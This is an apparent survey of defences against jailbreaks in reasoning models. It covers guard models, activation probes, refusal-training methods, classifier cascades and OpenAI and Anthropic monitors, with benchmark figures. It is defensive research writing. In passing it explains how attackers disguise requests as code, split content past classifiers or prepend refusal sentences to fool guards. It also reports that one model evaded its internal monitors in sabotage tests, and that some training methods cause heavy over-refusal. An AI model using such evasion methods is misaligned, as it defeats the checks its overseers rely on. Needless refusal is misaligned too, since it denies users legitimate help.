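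Testing at the lowest setting is sensible for estimating everyday safety, but it mainly measures what a model does with little deliberation and cannot show whether more would help. At that setting, the August models resisted jailbreaks about as well as their recent predecessors. The July version of GPT-5.6 Sol was similar to GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model. Both comparisons are between different models, so neither isolates the effect of reasoning effort.

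GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, brought a much larger change. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new robustness training, which, from its description, seems to have included practice against attacks. Zaremba and colleagues had deliberately avoided such practice. Attacker models generated some of the training data. OpenAI also trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red to help it resist attacks hidden in web pages and documents.

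Training against known attacks may teach a model to recognise only those attacks. To check this, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. It also used unfamiliar attackers that could adapt over several turns, and counted Astra as successful only if every attempt failed. This standard is demanding, since a model with a 99% chance of resisting each independent attempt has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 of them. Astra improved on earlier models here too, which suggests that the training generalised beyond the attacks it included.

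The fixed tests put older models at a disadvantage because attacker models designed the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI therefore expected the older models to do badly, and part of Astra's lead on these tests may reflect the choice of prompts.

A model could also refuse more jailbreaks because it is more cautious overall. OpenAI addresses this with a separate test, in which Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was more helpful with legitimate ones. Better discrimination between the two should produce both improvements, and none of the nine defences achieved both on the open models. But the test does not pair the cybersecurity jailbreaks with similar harmless requests, so it cannot show how much of the rise from 59% to 91.5% came from better judgement.

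Some of Astra's extra caution is intentional. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts that it considers higher risk. The cut-off for refusal therefore depends partly on information about the account that the request may not contain. OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards as a whole to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including for people doing legitimate security work.

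## Safety checks before the reasoning starts

A model trained to reason about safety can still reason its way out of refusing, so some developers try to decide whether to refuse before the reasoning starts. They can run a separate guard model on the request, apply a probe to the activations the request produces, or train the reasoning model to refuse immediately.

### Guard models that read the request

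A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. When it checks requests, it reads the same text the main model reads, and the software blocks whatever it labels unsafe. An operator can put a guard model in front of any system, including one whose weights are secret.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, labelled 85.3% correctly. It was right on 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones, many of which presented harmful requests as business or research. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the training data.

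The comparison probably exaggerates the drop. The new set had 135 harmful prompts and few harmless ones, while the public set included hundreds of ordinary conversations. A guard that let everything through would score 7% on the new set and more than a third on the public one. The Llama Guard models came close to doing that, letting through at least 97% of harmless prompts but catching only 5% to 22% of harmful ones. Two other guards sometimes wrote harmful content instead of a label.

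A guard also has to interpret requests about as well as the main model does. If the main model can decode a disguised request and the guard can't, the request gets through. The guard checks the request without the answer, while an exchange classifier checks both together.

### Probes on the activations

A probe reuses work the main model has already done, so it needs little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. The probes in the paper cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

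| Type of request | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attack request | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack request inside a very long prompt | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attack built up over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attack request disguised by another model | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security question | Flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
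| Ordinary short request | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The probe did as well as the language model on plain requests, but it missed twice as many disguised requests and twice as many that developed over several turns.

How well a probe detects attacks depends heavily on how it combines the activations. A simple probe that averaged over every token missed 99% of the attacks inside very long prompts. These prompts were often around 900,000 tokens long, so a 20-token request would contribute about 0.002% of the average. The selected probe instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

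Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, most flags are wrong when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are attacks. The probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 80 would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set the threshold.

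*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested a simpler probe design that reads only the last token of the prompt. In three open chat models, the probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests. They caught 64% to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates, and flagged 23% to 36% of XSTest's harmless requests. Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but cause more false alarms.

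The probes often missed evidence from earlier in the prompt. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and in all of them the same probe detected harm at the words of that request, but its score had dropped by the last token. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt does not solve the problem, because that rule flagged every harmless XSTest request as well as every jailbreak.

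Doda had more success with a statistical model of how the activations change from token to token, trained only on plain requests. It caught at least 97% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless requests. Testing harmless requests in the jailbreak templates would show whether it was detecting only the hidden request or also the template. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished defence.

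Probes often raise false alarms on requests that only sound harmful. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports false alarm rates of 29% to 42% and finds that a threshold chosen on one dataset does not suit another. Kwon's probe scores had shifted similarly between differently worded sets of requests.

### DirectRefusal

Developers can also train the reasoning model itself to refuse immediately. Huang, Hu and colleagues did this in *Safety Tax* (2025) with DirectRefusal, a dataset of harmful questions in which every refusal follows the same short reasoning trace. After training on 1,000 examples, the reasoning model s1.1-32B gave harmful answers to 0.8% of harmful test questions, down from 60.4%. Its average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. Training on SafeChain, a dataset of full traces and safe answers from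 a larger model, reduced harmful answers less, to 30.8%, but kept accuracy higher, at 56.3%.

The loss of accuracy seems to depend on how the training is done. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used DirectRefusal on Qwen3 models but trained only a small set of added weights. Qwen3-4B's average reasoning accuracy hardly changed, going from 74.5% to 74.3%.

Over-refusal was much worse. Qwen3-0.6B refused 5.2% of XSTest's harmless requests before the training and 83.6% after it. Three larger Qwen3 models went from refusing about 1% or less to refusing between 32% and 62%. DirectRefusal contains only refusals, so it doesn't teach a model which alarming requests to answer. Kim and Kim's models had learned to link alarming words to a stock opening. A fixed trace can't count as deliberation, because it is identical for every request, and it gives a reasoning model the same kind of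 shortcut.

### PreSafe: training the decision into the activations

In March 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues published a more selective method, PreSafe, in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*. They had noticed that distilled DeepSeek models are much safer with their reasoning traces switched off. On the StrongReject test, the attack success rate of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-7B) was 70.9% with a trace and 3.1% without one. But switching off the trace also cut the model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 50% to 19%. PreSafe is meant to keep the reasoning and add the refusals that the model would give without a trace.

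The training signal comes from two "teacher" models that already refuse well, R1-7B with its reasoning trace switched off and the larger DeepSeek-V3. The researchers gave the teachers requests and recorded 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. They then trained a small classifier, based on an older text model called BERT, to predict these labels from the request. The classifier can estimate the probability of refusal for many more requests without running the teachers again.

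Next, the researchers attached a temporary output layer to the reasoning model. It averages the model's last-layer activations over the tokens of the request and turns the average into a refusal probability, p. If t is the classifier's probability for the same request, the loss is

−[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

When t is 0.9, this loss falls from 1.12 at p = 0.3 to 0.33 at p = 0.9. Reducing it changes the model's own weights as well as the temporary layer, so the activations come to separate requests the model should refuse from those it should answer. In effect, PreSafe uses a probe to train the model instead of to monitor it.

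At the same time, ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests without a reasoning trace and to reason as usual about harmless ones. GPT-5 generated the training requests, about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless. After training, the researchers discard the classifier and the temporary layer, so the finished model needs no extra component.

They compared PreSafe with SafeChain and with R2D, which trains a model to reason about safety in its trace. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused, first for harmful StrongReject requests and then for 500 ordinary harmless ones.

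| Model | No added training | SafeChain | R2D | PreSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 34.0 / 4.0 | 45.2 / 9.6 | 83.7 / 38.2 | 94.6 / 11.4 |
| R1-8B | 47.1 / 4.4 | 38.8 / 7.8 | 91.9 / 44.8 | 92.9 / 7.0 |
| R1-14B | 49.4 / 7.8 | 47.1 / 1.0 | 94.2 / 37.2 | 95.2 / 8.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 / 16.8 | 51.6 / 8.6 | 90.6 / 50.0 | 97.1 / 10.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.6 / 11.8 | 40.7 / 11.0 | 98.5 / 71.8 | 95.5 / 10.8 |
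| Skywork-OR1-7B | 33.0 / 9.0 | 48.7 / 1.4 | 84.0 / 37.6 | 93.0 / 13.8 |

SafeChain made four of the six models refuse fewer harmful requests than before. R2D came close to PreSafe on harmful requests in several models, but it also made them refuse 37% to 72% of the harmless ones. PreSafe had little effect on reasoning in R1-7B, whose accuracy fell from 50% to 46% on the competition problems and rose slightly on two other tests.

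PreSafe's over-refusal rates of 7% to 14% are not comparable with the 83.6% for DirectRefusal. Chen and colleagues used everyday instructions from Alpaca, which give a model little reason to refuse, while XSTest's requests sound dangerous. The two groups probably also labeled refusals differently. Before any added training, Qwen3-8B refused 11.8% of the Alpaca instructions in Chen and colleagues' study but only 0.4% of the XSTest requests in Lee and colleagues' study, even though XSTest would be expected to prompt more refusals.

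PreSafe did less well on disguised requests, cutting attack success on WildJailbreak from 51–64% to 14–25%. In R1-7B, most of that improvement came from the temporary layer. Without the layer, fine-tuning on immediate refusals still stopped most plain requests, with attack success of 11.2% on StrongReject compared with 5.4% for the full method. It stopped far fewer disguised requests, with attack success of 53.6% on WildJailbreak compared with 18.8% for the full method.

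Lee and colleagues also found that immediate refusals alone can be a poor training signal. When they removed the reasoning from the refusals in ThinkSafe's training data, the average of three harmful-answer rates and the over-refusal rate rose from 29.5% to 44.4% in R1-7B and from 19.1% to 33.7% in R1-8B, though it fell slightly in Qwen3-0.6B.

A teacher's weaknesses can carry over to the trained model. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues used each DeepSeek model as its own teacher, with its reasoning trace switched off. After training, R1-7B had an attack success rate of 24.4% on WildJailbreak, almost the same as its teacher's 24.8%. R1-14B's rate was 1.8%, far below its teacher's 14.5%, so a trained model can also be safer than its teacher.

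### Safety cues at the start of the trace

Other methods try to influence the opening of the trace and leave the outcome to the reasoning that follows. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, trained models to begin their traces with an eight-token reminder to think about safety whenever a request is harmful. The training covers only the reminder. In R1-8B, the rate of harmful answers on StrongReject fell from 37.3% to zero. The model also repeated the reminder later in its trace, more than eight times on average under one type of adversarial attack.

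The wording of the cue affects how much reasoning follows. When Jeung and colleagues trained R1-8B to open with an outright refusal instead of the reminder, the rate of harmful answers on another test was 2.0% rather than 7.7%. But accuracy on a mathematics test was 75.8% rather than 84.0%, because the model sometimes refused to solve ordinary problems.

Other researchers have had very different results with SafePath on the same model. In *First Token Matters*, Yang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 2.6% on StrongReject, but the model refused 74.8% of XSTest's harmless requests. Lee and colleagues found that SafePath had almost no effect, with 51.4% harmful answers and 0.4% over-refusal. The original training took only 20 steps for this model, so small differences in the set-up may determine how strongly the model learns the cue.

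Yang and colleagues developed their own cue, SafeToken, after finding that the refusal signal drops at the first token the model generates. They placed one artificial token at that position and trained the list of numbers that represents it, without changing the model's weights. For R1-8B, that list has 4,096 numbers, and training takes minutes on one graphics processor. The software then adds the token to every request, harmful or not.

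| Test | R1-8B, before | R1-8B, with SafeToken | R1-7B, before | R1-7B, with SafeToken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, StrongReject | 37.3% | 2.2% | 49.2% | 4.8% |
| Attack success, adversarial suffixes | 62.0% | 25.3% | 64.5% | 16.0% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 50.8% | 23.2% | 52.7% | 24.9% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 5.2% | 11.6% | 13.2% | 37.2% |

A single token nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests. It raised over-refusal by 6.4 points in R1-8B, but it left R1-7B refusing more than a third of the harmless requests. About a quarter of the WildJailbreak requests still succeeded in both models.

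The same method failed when the researchers put the token before the prompt. Attack success on StrongReject was 41.9% in R1-8B and 64.9% in R1-7B, higher than with no token. Each position in these models can draw only on the text before it, so a token at the very start has the same activations for every request and can't respond to what the person asked, as a token after the request can. The researchers used identical training settings for both positions, so a front token might do somewhat better with settings of its own.

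### What later reasoning can change

When a guard model or a probe blocks a request, or a PreSafe model refuses it outright, the model writes no reasoning trace in which it could rationalize complying, and the late loss of refusal that *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* describes can't occur. SafePath and SafeToken offer less protection, because the model still reasons after the cue and may still comply.

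A refusal at this stage is final even when it is mistaken. If a check blocks a programmer's question about killing a frozen process, the model never does the reasoning that might have shown the question to be harmless. If a check wrongly passes a harmful request, the model can still refuse later, but only if its reasoning or a further check detects the harm.

Disguised requests are the main source of such misses, because every early check depends on a first reading of the request. Chua and colleagues found, for example, that disguising a request as code can suppress the harmfulness signal that a probe or Latent Guard needs. Yang and colleagues suggest that SafeToken does worse on jailbreaks for a similar reason. The token helps a model act on harm it has recognised, but a disguise can stop the model from recognising the harm.

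Some harm is not apparent from the request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that 15 models refused nearly all harmful requests stated outright but only about half or fewer, on average, when they had to infer the harmful aim from a long context. A reasonable question can also lead to a dangerous answer if the model supplies more detail than the person needed, and a check that runs before the answer exists cannot detect that extra detail.

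### When early refusal is cheaper

Blocking a request before the model starts reasoning avoids generating a trace. In Failure First's data, models used an average of 737 reasoning tokens before a refusal. SafePath doesn't avoid this computation, because the model still writes a full trace, and Jeung and colleagues found that its running time was close to the original model's. They also found that models trained on DirectRefusal ran faster, but they measured this on reasoning tests, where the models reasoned less and answered fewer questions correctly.

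A separate guard model has to read every request, so whether it saves compute depends on how many it blocks. Suppose each check uses as much compute as 20 tokens of the main model's reasoning, and each block saves 737 tokens. The guard then saves compute overall only if it blocks more than 2.7% of requests. A probe uses little enough compute to break even at a far lower rate, and a PreSafe model needs no extra compute for checks after training.

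Early refusal therefore saves compute most reliably on plainly harmful requests, which good probes and PreSafe models usually catch. The saving is less certain for borderline requests, because people often reword and resend a question that was wrongly refused, and the system then has to process both versions.

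## Safety checks on the answer, and combinations of checks

A check that reads the answer can catch harm that was not apparent from the request, even when the model's reasoning is flawed. The model may have failed to identify the harm, identified it without refusing, or produced a justification for complying. In each case, the harmful text still has to appear in the answer, where a separate classifier can detect it. The classifier does not read the reasoning trace, so that justification does not affect its result. In Answer-Then-Check, by contrast, the model that wrote the draft also judges it.

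When a safety check runs on the answer, the operator pays to generate answers that the check then blocks, and has to decide when to run the check. Waiting for the complete answer delays everything the user sees. Checking the answer as the model writes it avoids the delay, but the user may see the start of a harmful answer before the check stops it.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) protected Claude with one classifier that checks requests and another that checks answers. Both are trained on examples generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes permitted and forbidden requests and answers,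 and the researchers add translated, paraphrased and disguised versions. They can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples.

After every token, the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The software stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. In training, every partial answer has the same label as the whole answer, so the classifier learns to recognise openings that tend to lead to harmful text.

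Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, with prizes of up to $15,000. They tried for more than 3,000 hours to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but the researchers traced it to a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

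The early version refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers trained a more selective one. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new version reduced attack success from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. It also raised the refusal rate on Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Automated tests can't show what a determined person would find. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty programme, which pays people to find flaws, and one universal jailbreak succeeded. This is a single method that works on most harmful questions in a field, so it is far more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once.

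### Judging the request and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a weakness in checking the request and the answer separately, and a replacement for those checks. Testers had got past the two classifiers by splitting or disguising harmful content so that neither the request nor the answer looked harmful alone. Such disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one disguise and to 32% under another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

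An exchange classifier reads the request and then the answer, a batch of tokens at a time, keeping the request in context. A coded answer may look harmless by itself, but the request usually contains the key to the code. The researchers needed no new training method, because their existing request classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

In tests with human attackers, the exchange classifier roughly halved the rate at which they found serious flaws. It used 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers because a larger model now processed every answer.

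### The cost of a cascade

A cascade reduces the cost by running a cheap classifier on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. Let c be the cost of the first stage as a fraction of the second's, and let e be the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on. Compared with running the second stage on everything, the cost is

c + e

In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second stage alone on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 0.33 / 0.43, or 77%, of the cascade's compute, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

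The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier exchange classifier when measured. A newer, more efficient second stage accounts for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula gives.

Sending fewer exchanges to the second stage would have saved little more compute. Halving the share from 10% to 5% lowers the total from 0.43 to 0.38, because the first stage still processes every exchange. Keeping the share at 10% but using a first stage that needed almost no compute would lower the total to about 0.10.

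The final system therefore uses a probe as its first stage. In the researchers' example from an open model, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate classifier. Anthropic's probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, so the formula puts the computation at about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. The measured computation also fell by a factor of eight.

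### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

A probe that runs during an answer scores the text before the answer is finished. Suppose two exchanges begin identically, and only one later turns harmful. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so the shared opening is labelled harmful in one and harmless in the other. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for that opening, even though it is harmless.

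Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. They first average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger a flag. If z(t) is the averaged score at token t, that token's share of the training loss is

w(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s))

where the sum runs over all the positions s in the exchange. A token with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost, even if the exchange later turns harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is very costly, which suits a system where one flag can stop the whole answer.

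When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines the probe's score with the second classifier's, weighted 55% to 45%. The combination blocked more attacks than either did alone. The probe and the classifier also made less similar judgements than two separate classifiers did, probably because the probe reads Claude's activations while the classifier reads only the text.

Anthropic also says that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. That may be true of many attacks, but Chua and colleagues found that disguising a request as code weakened the internal signs of harm too. The probe also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

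### Results with human attackers

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Compute use is relative to the first system's, and refusals are the share of ordinary traffic that each system would block.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Refusals | Compute cost |
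|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer checks | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is much better established than the fall in flaws. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 flaws on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and prizes between rounds. The results are consistent with a real improvement, but they don't show that the last system is almost four times as robust as the first.

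The time attackers needed supports the same conclusion, with similar uncertainty. Four universal attacks on the first system took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' estimates, while the only one on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Nobody in the programme found an attack that made the last system answer all eight questions, in more than 1,700 hours of trying.

The two-stage cascade had passed a similar test. None of the programme's testers found one attack that drew nearly fully detailed answers to all the test questions. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A test of this kind therefore shows how hard a system was for one group to break.

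Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38-point increase in the original 2025 system. Compared with the 0.073% for separate checks in the table, the drop is 32%, and the plain cascade refused even less. Most users would rarely notice refusals at any of these rates.

### When two checks miss the same attacks

How much a second check helps depends on how the system combines the two verdicts, and on whether the checks tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose one check misses 10% of attacks and another misses 5%. If either can block an exchange, an attack gets through only when both miss it. With a and b as the two miss rates and r as the correlation between their misses, the share that gets through is

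ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

When the errors are independent, r is zero and 0.5% of attacks get through (0.10 × 0.05). At a correlation of 0.5, the second term adds 3.3 percentage points, so 3.8% get through. If the better check missed only attacks that the other also missed, 5% would get through and the weaker check would stop no additional attacks.

In a cascade where both stages must flag an exchange before the system blocks it, a miss at either stage lets the attack through.

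| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Either check can block | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| Both checks must flag | 14.5% | 11.2% |

A cascade therefore needs a first stage that rarely misses an attack, even if it raises many false alarms. If the first stage missed 1% of attacks instead of 10%, and the stages' errors were independent, just under 6% of attacks would get through. False alarms at the first stage only add computation, because the second stage can still let those exchanges continue. Cunningham and colleagues accordingly set the first stage of their cascade to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

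These percentages are averages over a fixed set of attacks, but attackers do not choose attacks at random. Someone who keeps trying will probably find an attack that gets through, and can then reuse it. If that attack works on most questions, the average rate is no longer a good measure of the remaining protection.

Developers also have no general way to close every gap. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. The proof covers models that can produce any finite text. For instance, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever delete a file, so no guard can perfectly enforce a rule against writing programs that delete files. But the theorem does not establish how often a practical guard will be wrong, and a guard that is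 rarely wrong may be good enough.

### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI protects its GPT-5.6 models with a cascade that covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, a fast classifier first checks only whether a message concerns one of these subjects. If it does, a "safety reasoner", a language model trained for the purpose, identifies the kind of threat, if any, that the response involves and blocks the response if the risk is high. A student's biology homework may reach the safety reasoner but should not be blocked.

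The safety reasoner resembles an open model that OpenAI released for the same kind of work. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* warns that this open model can be slow and expensive to run, which is a good reason to use such a model only as a second stage. The report also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate than a model reasoning directly from a policy.

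The two more capable GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, also have activation classifiers, which monitor the model's activations while it writes. If the classifiers detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. The answer then either continues or ends there. Most users see no delay, and when a harmful passage triggers the pause, the system can stop it before anyone sees it.

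The system card gives the share of difficult test cases that the monitors caught.

| Field | From the request | From the answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it, the two checks often miss the same cases. Together they missed 5% of the biology cases and 19% of the cybersecurity cases, but would have missed only about 1% and 5% if their errors were independent. Under that definition, the request check caught almost nothing in cybersecurity that the answer check missed.

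OpenAI tries to reduce such overlap by training the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers. On the most serious biology requests, Sol's answers were safe slightly less often than those of GPT-5.5 (94.3% against 95.8%), while its refusals of harmless requests fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. A developer can accept that trade-off more easily when separate monitors can catch some of the unsafe answers the model gives.

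OpenAI tested the full system with a universal jailbreak that its automated search had found. With no blocking, Sol solved 83% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under this jailbreak, almost the same as without the jailbreak. The safeguards reduced that to 10%, and later fixes reduced it to zero. But OpenAI made those fixes after studying this attack, so the zero does not apply to new attacks.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the classifiers' verdicts and the safety reasoner's chain of thought, which real attackers cannot see. OpenAI worked to block the attacks they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Anthropic's testers worked on weapons questions under different conditions, so the two sets of results do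 not show which company's system is stronger.

OpenAI strengthened GPT-6 Astra's own refusals and let the monitors draw on more context for high-risk users. It also added classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop work that the user has not authorised. Unlike a check on the answer, these classifiers depend partly on what the model writes in its reasoning trace. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

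### Guard models that trust a refusal

A guard model can itself rely on the opening words of an answer. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that adding a refusal sentence to a harmful answer could make a guard label it harmless.

The training data encourages this shortcut. Developers usually get safe examples from models that refuse harmful requests and unsafe examples from models that comply. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, 10,651 of the answers to harmful requests are refusals, and all of them are labeled "unharmful". A guard can therefore learn to treat an answer with a refusal as safe without checking what follows the refusal.

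Feng and colleagues added each of three refusal sentences to the start of 282 harmful answers and gave the results to nine guards. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that were not refusals. The table gives the share of all the harmful answers that a guard had caught but then passed after at least one of the three additions.

| Guard model | With a refusal | With a control sentence |
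|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard originally caught 67.4% of these answers, so the refusals undid more than half of its correct detections. The two Nemotron guards were barely affected. Their developers trained them on a wider variety of safe answers, including explanations of the harm and offers of other help. This is consistent with the training data causing the shortcut, although the guards also differ in other ways.

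Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data is not public, also showed the shortcut. After a refusal was added to the harmful answers, the larger versions passed about 6% of them, and the smaller versions passed 18% and 9%. Answers with the refusal in the middle or at the end often passed too, so the guards were not reacting only to the first few words.

Misreading the whole answer as a refusal can explain only some of the guards' errors. Five of the guards also give a separate verdict on whether the answer is a refusal. When a refusal sentence changed Qwen3Guard-8B's verdict to harmless, the guard also switched to labeling the answer a refusal in only 19% of cases, compared with 62% for WildGuard.

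The researchers then disabled the parts of seven guards that produced the shortcut. These parts made up at most 8.6% of the components they considered. The average share of harmful answers that got past the guards because they opened with a refusal fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards still recognised 96.9% of genuine refusals, down from 98.9%. More varied training data might prevent the problem.

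The shortcut also matters when nobody is attacking the guard. Some models open with a refusal and then supply part of what the person wanted, and a guard that relies on the opening will pass those answers. In a combined system, the model's opening refusal would make the next check less reliable.

### Comparing checks on requests and answers

Two 2026 studies compare checks on requests with checks on answers. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten published types of attack on models with filters on both requests and answers. Nearly every type was detected by at least one filter, so success rates measured on a model alone probably overstate how well these attacks would work on a protected service. But an operator who ran every filter would also get every filter's false alarms.

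The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Guard as the filter.

| Disguise | Succeeds without a filter | Filter flags the request | Filter flags the answer | Filter flags neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by another model | 16% | 67% | 11% | 27% |
| Hidden in code | 38% | 56% | 61% | 20% |
| Reworded inside a scenario | 56% | 89% | 62% | 6% |

The answer check did better than the request check only when the request was hidden in code. Its 11% in the first row is low because the model had refused most of those requests, which left little harmful text to flag. The last column also includes such refusals, so it overstates how many attacks would succeed.

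The choice of filter can matter more than where it is placed. Xin and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged only 5% of the requests hidden in code and 24% of the answers to them.

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured what users would see. The researchers, from Microsoft and the interpretability company Goodfire, used 1,250 handwritten prompts, many of them harmful, about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. They also used 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection, with a different filter. They counted an outcome as useful if the user would get a safe and relevant answer, and as harmful if the user would get a harmful one.

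| Check | Useful, handwritten | Harmful, handwritten | Useful, ToxicChat | Harmful, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 47.8% | 1.28% | 84.3% | 0.28% |
| Answer only | 85.7% | 2.40% | 92.6% | 0.62% |
| Both | 45.8% | 0.96% | 83.2% | 0.19% |
| Answer, then rewrite | 95.0% | 2.40% | 96.0% | 0.62% |

Checking only the answer kept many more useful outcomes than checking the request, because the models already handled most harmful requests safely and a request check blocks those exchanges before the model can respond. The measure also favours answer checks, because it counts a model's refusal of a harmful request as useful if the model explains why, but doesn't count a standard block message. This matters most in the handwritten set, where harmful prompts are common, and probably explains part of the 38-point gap between the first two rows.

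The best choice therefore depends on how much harm an operator will tolerate. On the handwritten prompts, an operator who accepted harmful answers in 2.4% of exchanges would check only the answer. With a limit of 2%, the request check would be the most useful option, and with a limit of 1% the operator would need both checks. No option met a limit below 0.96%.

The answer filter was weak. With no check, the models gave 46 harmful answers to the handwritten prompts, and the filter missed 30 of them. Only 16 of the 120 answers it flagged were harmful. Hu and colleagues note that both of their filters suit short, prompt-like text better than long answers, so a filter trained on answers might change the comparison.

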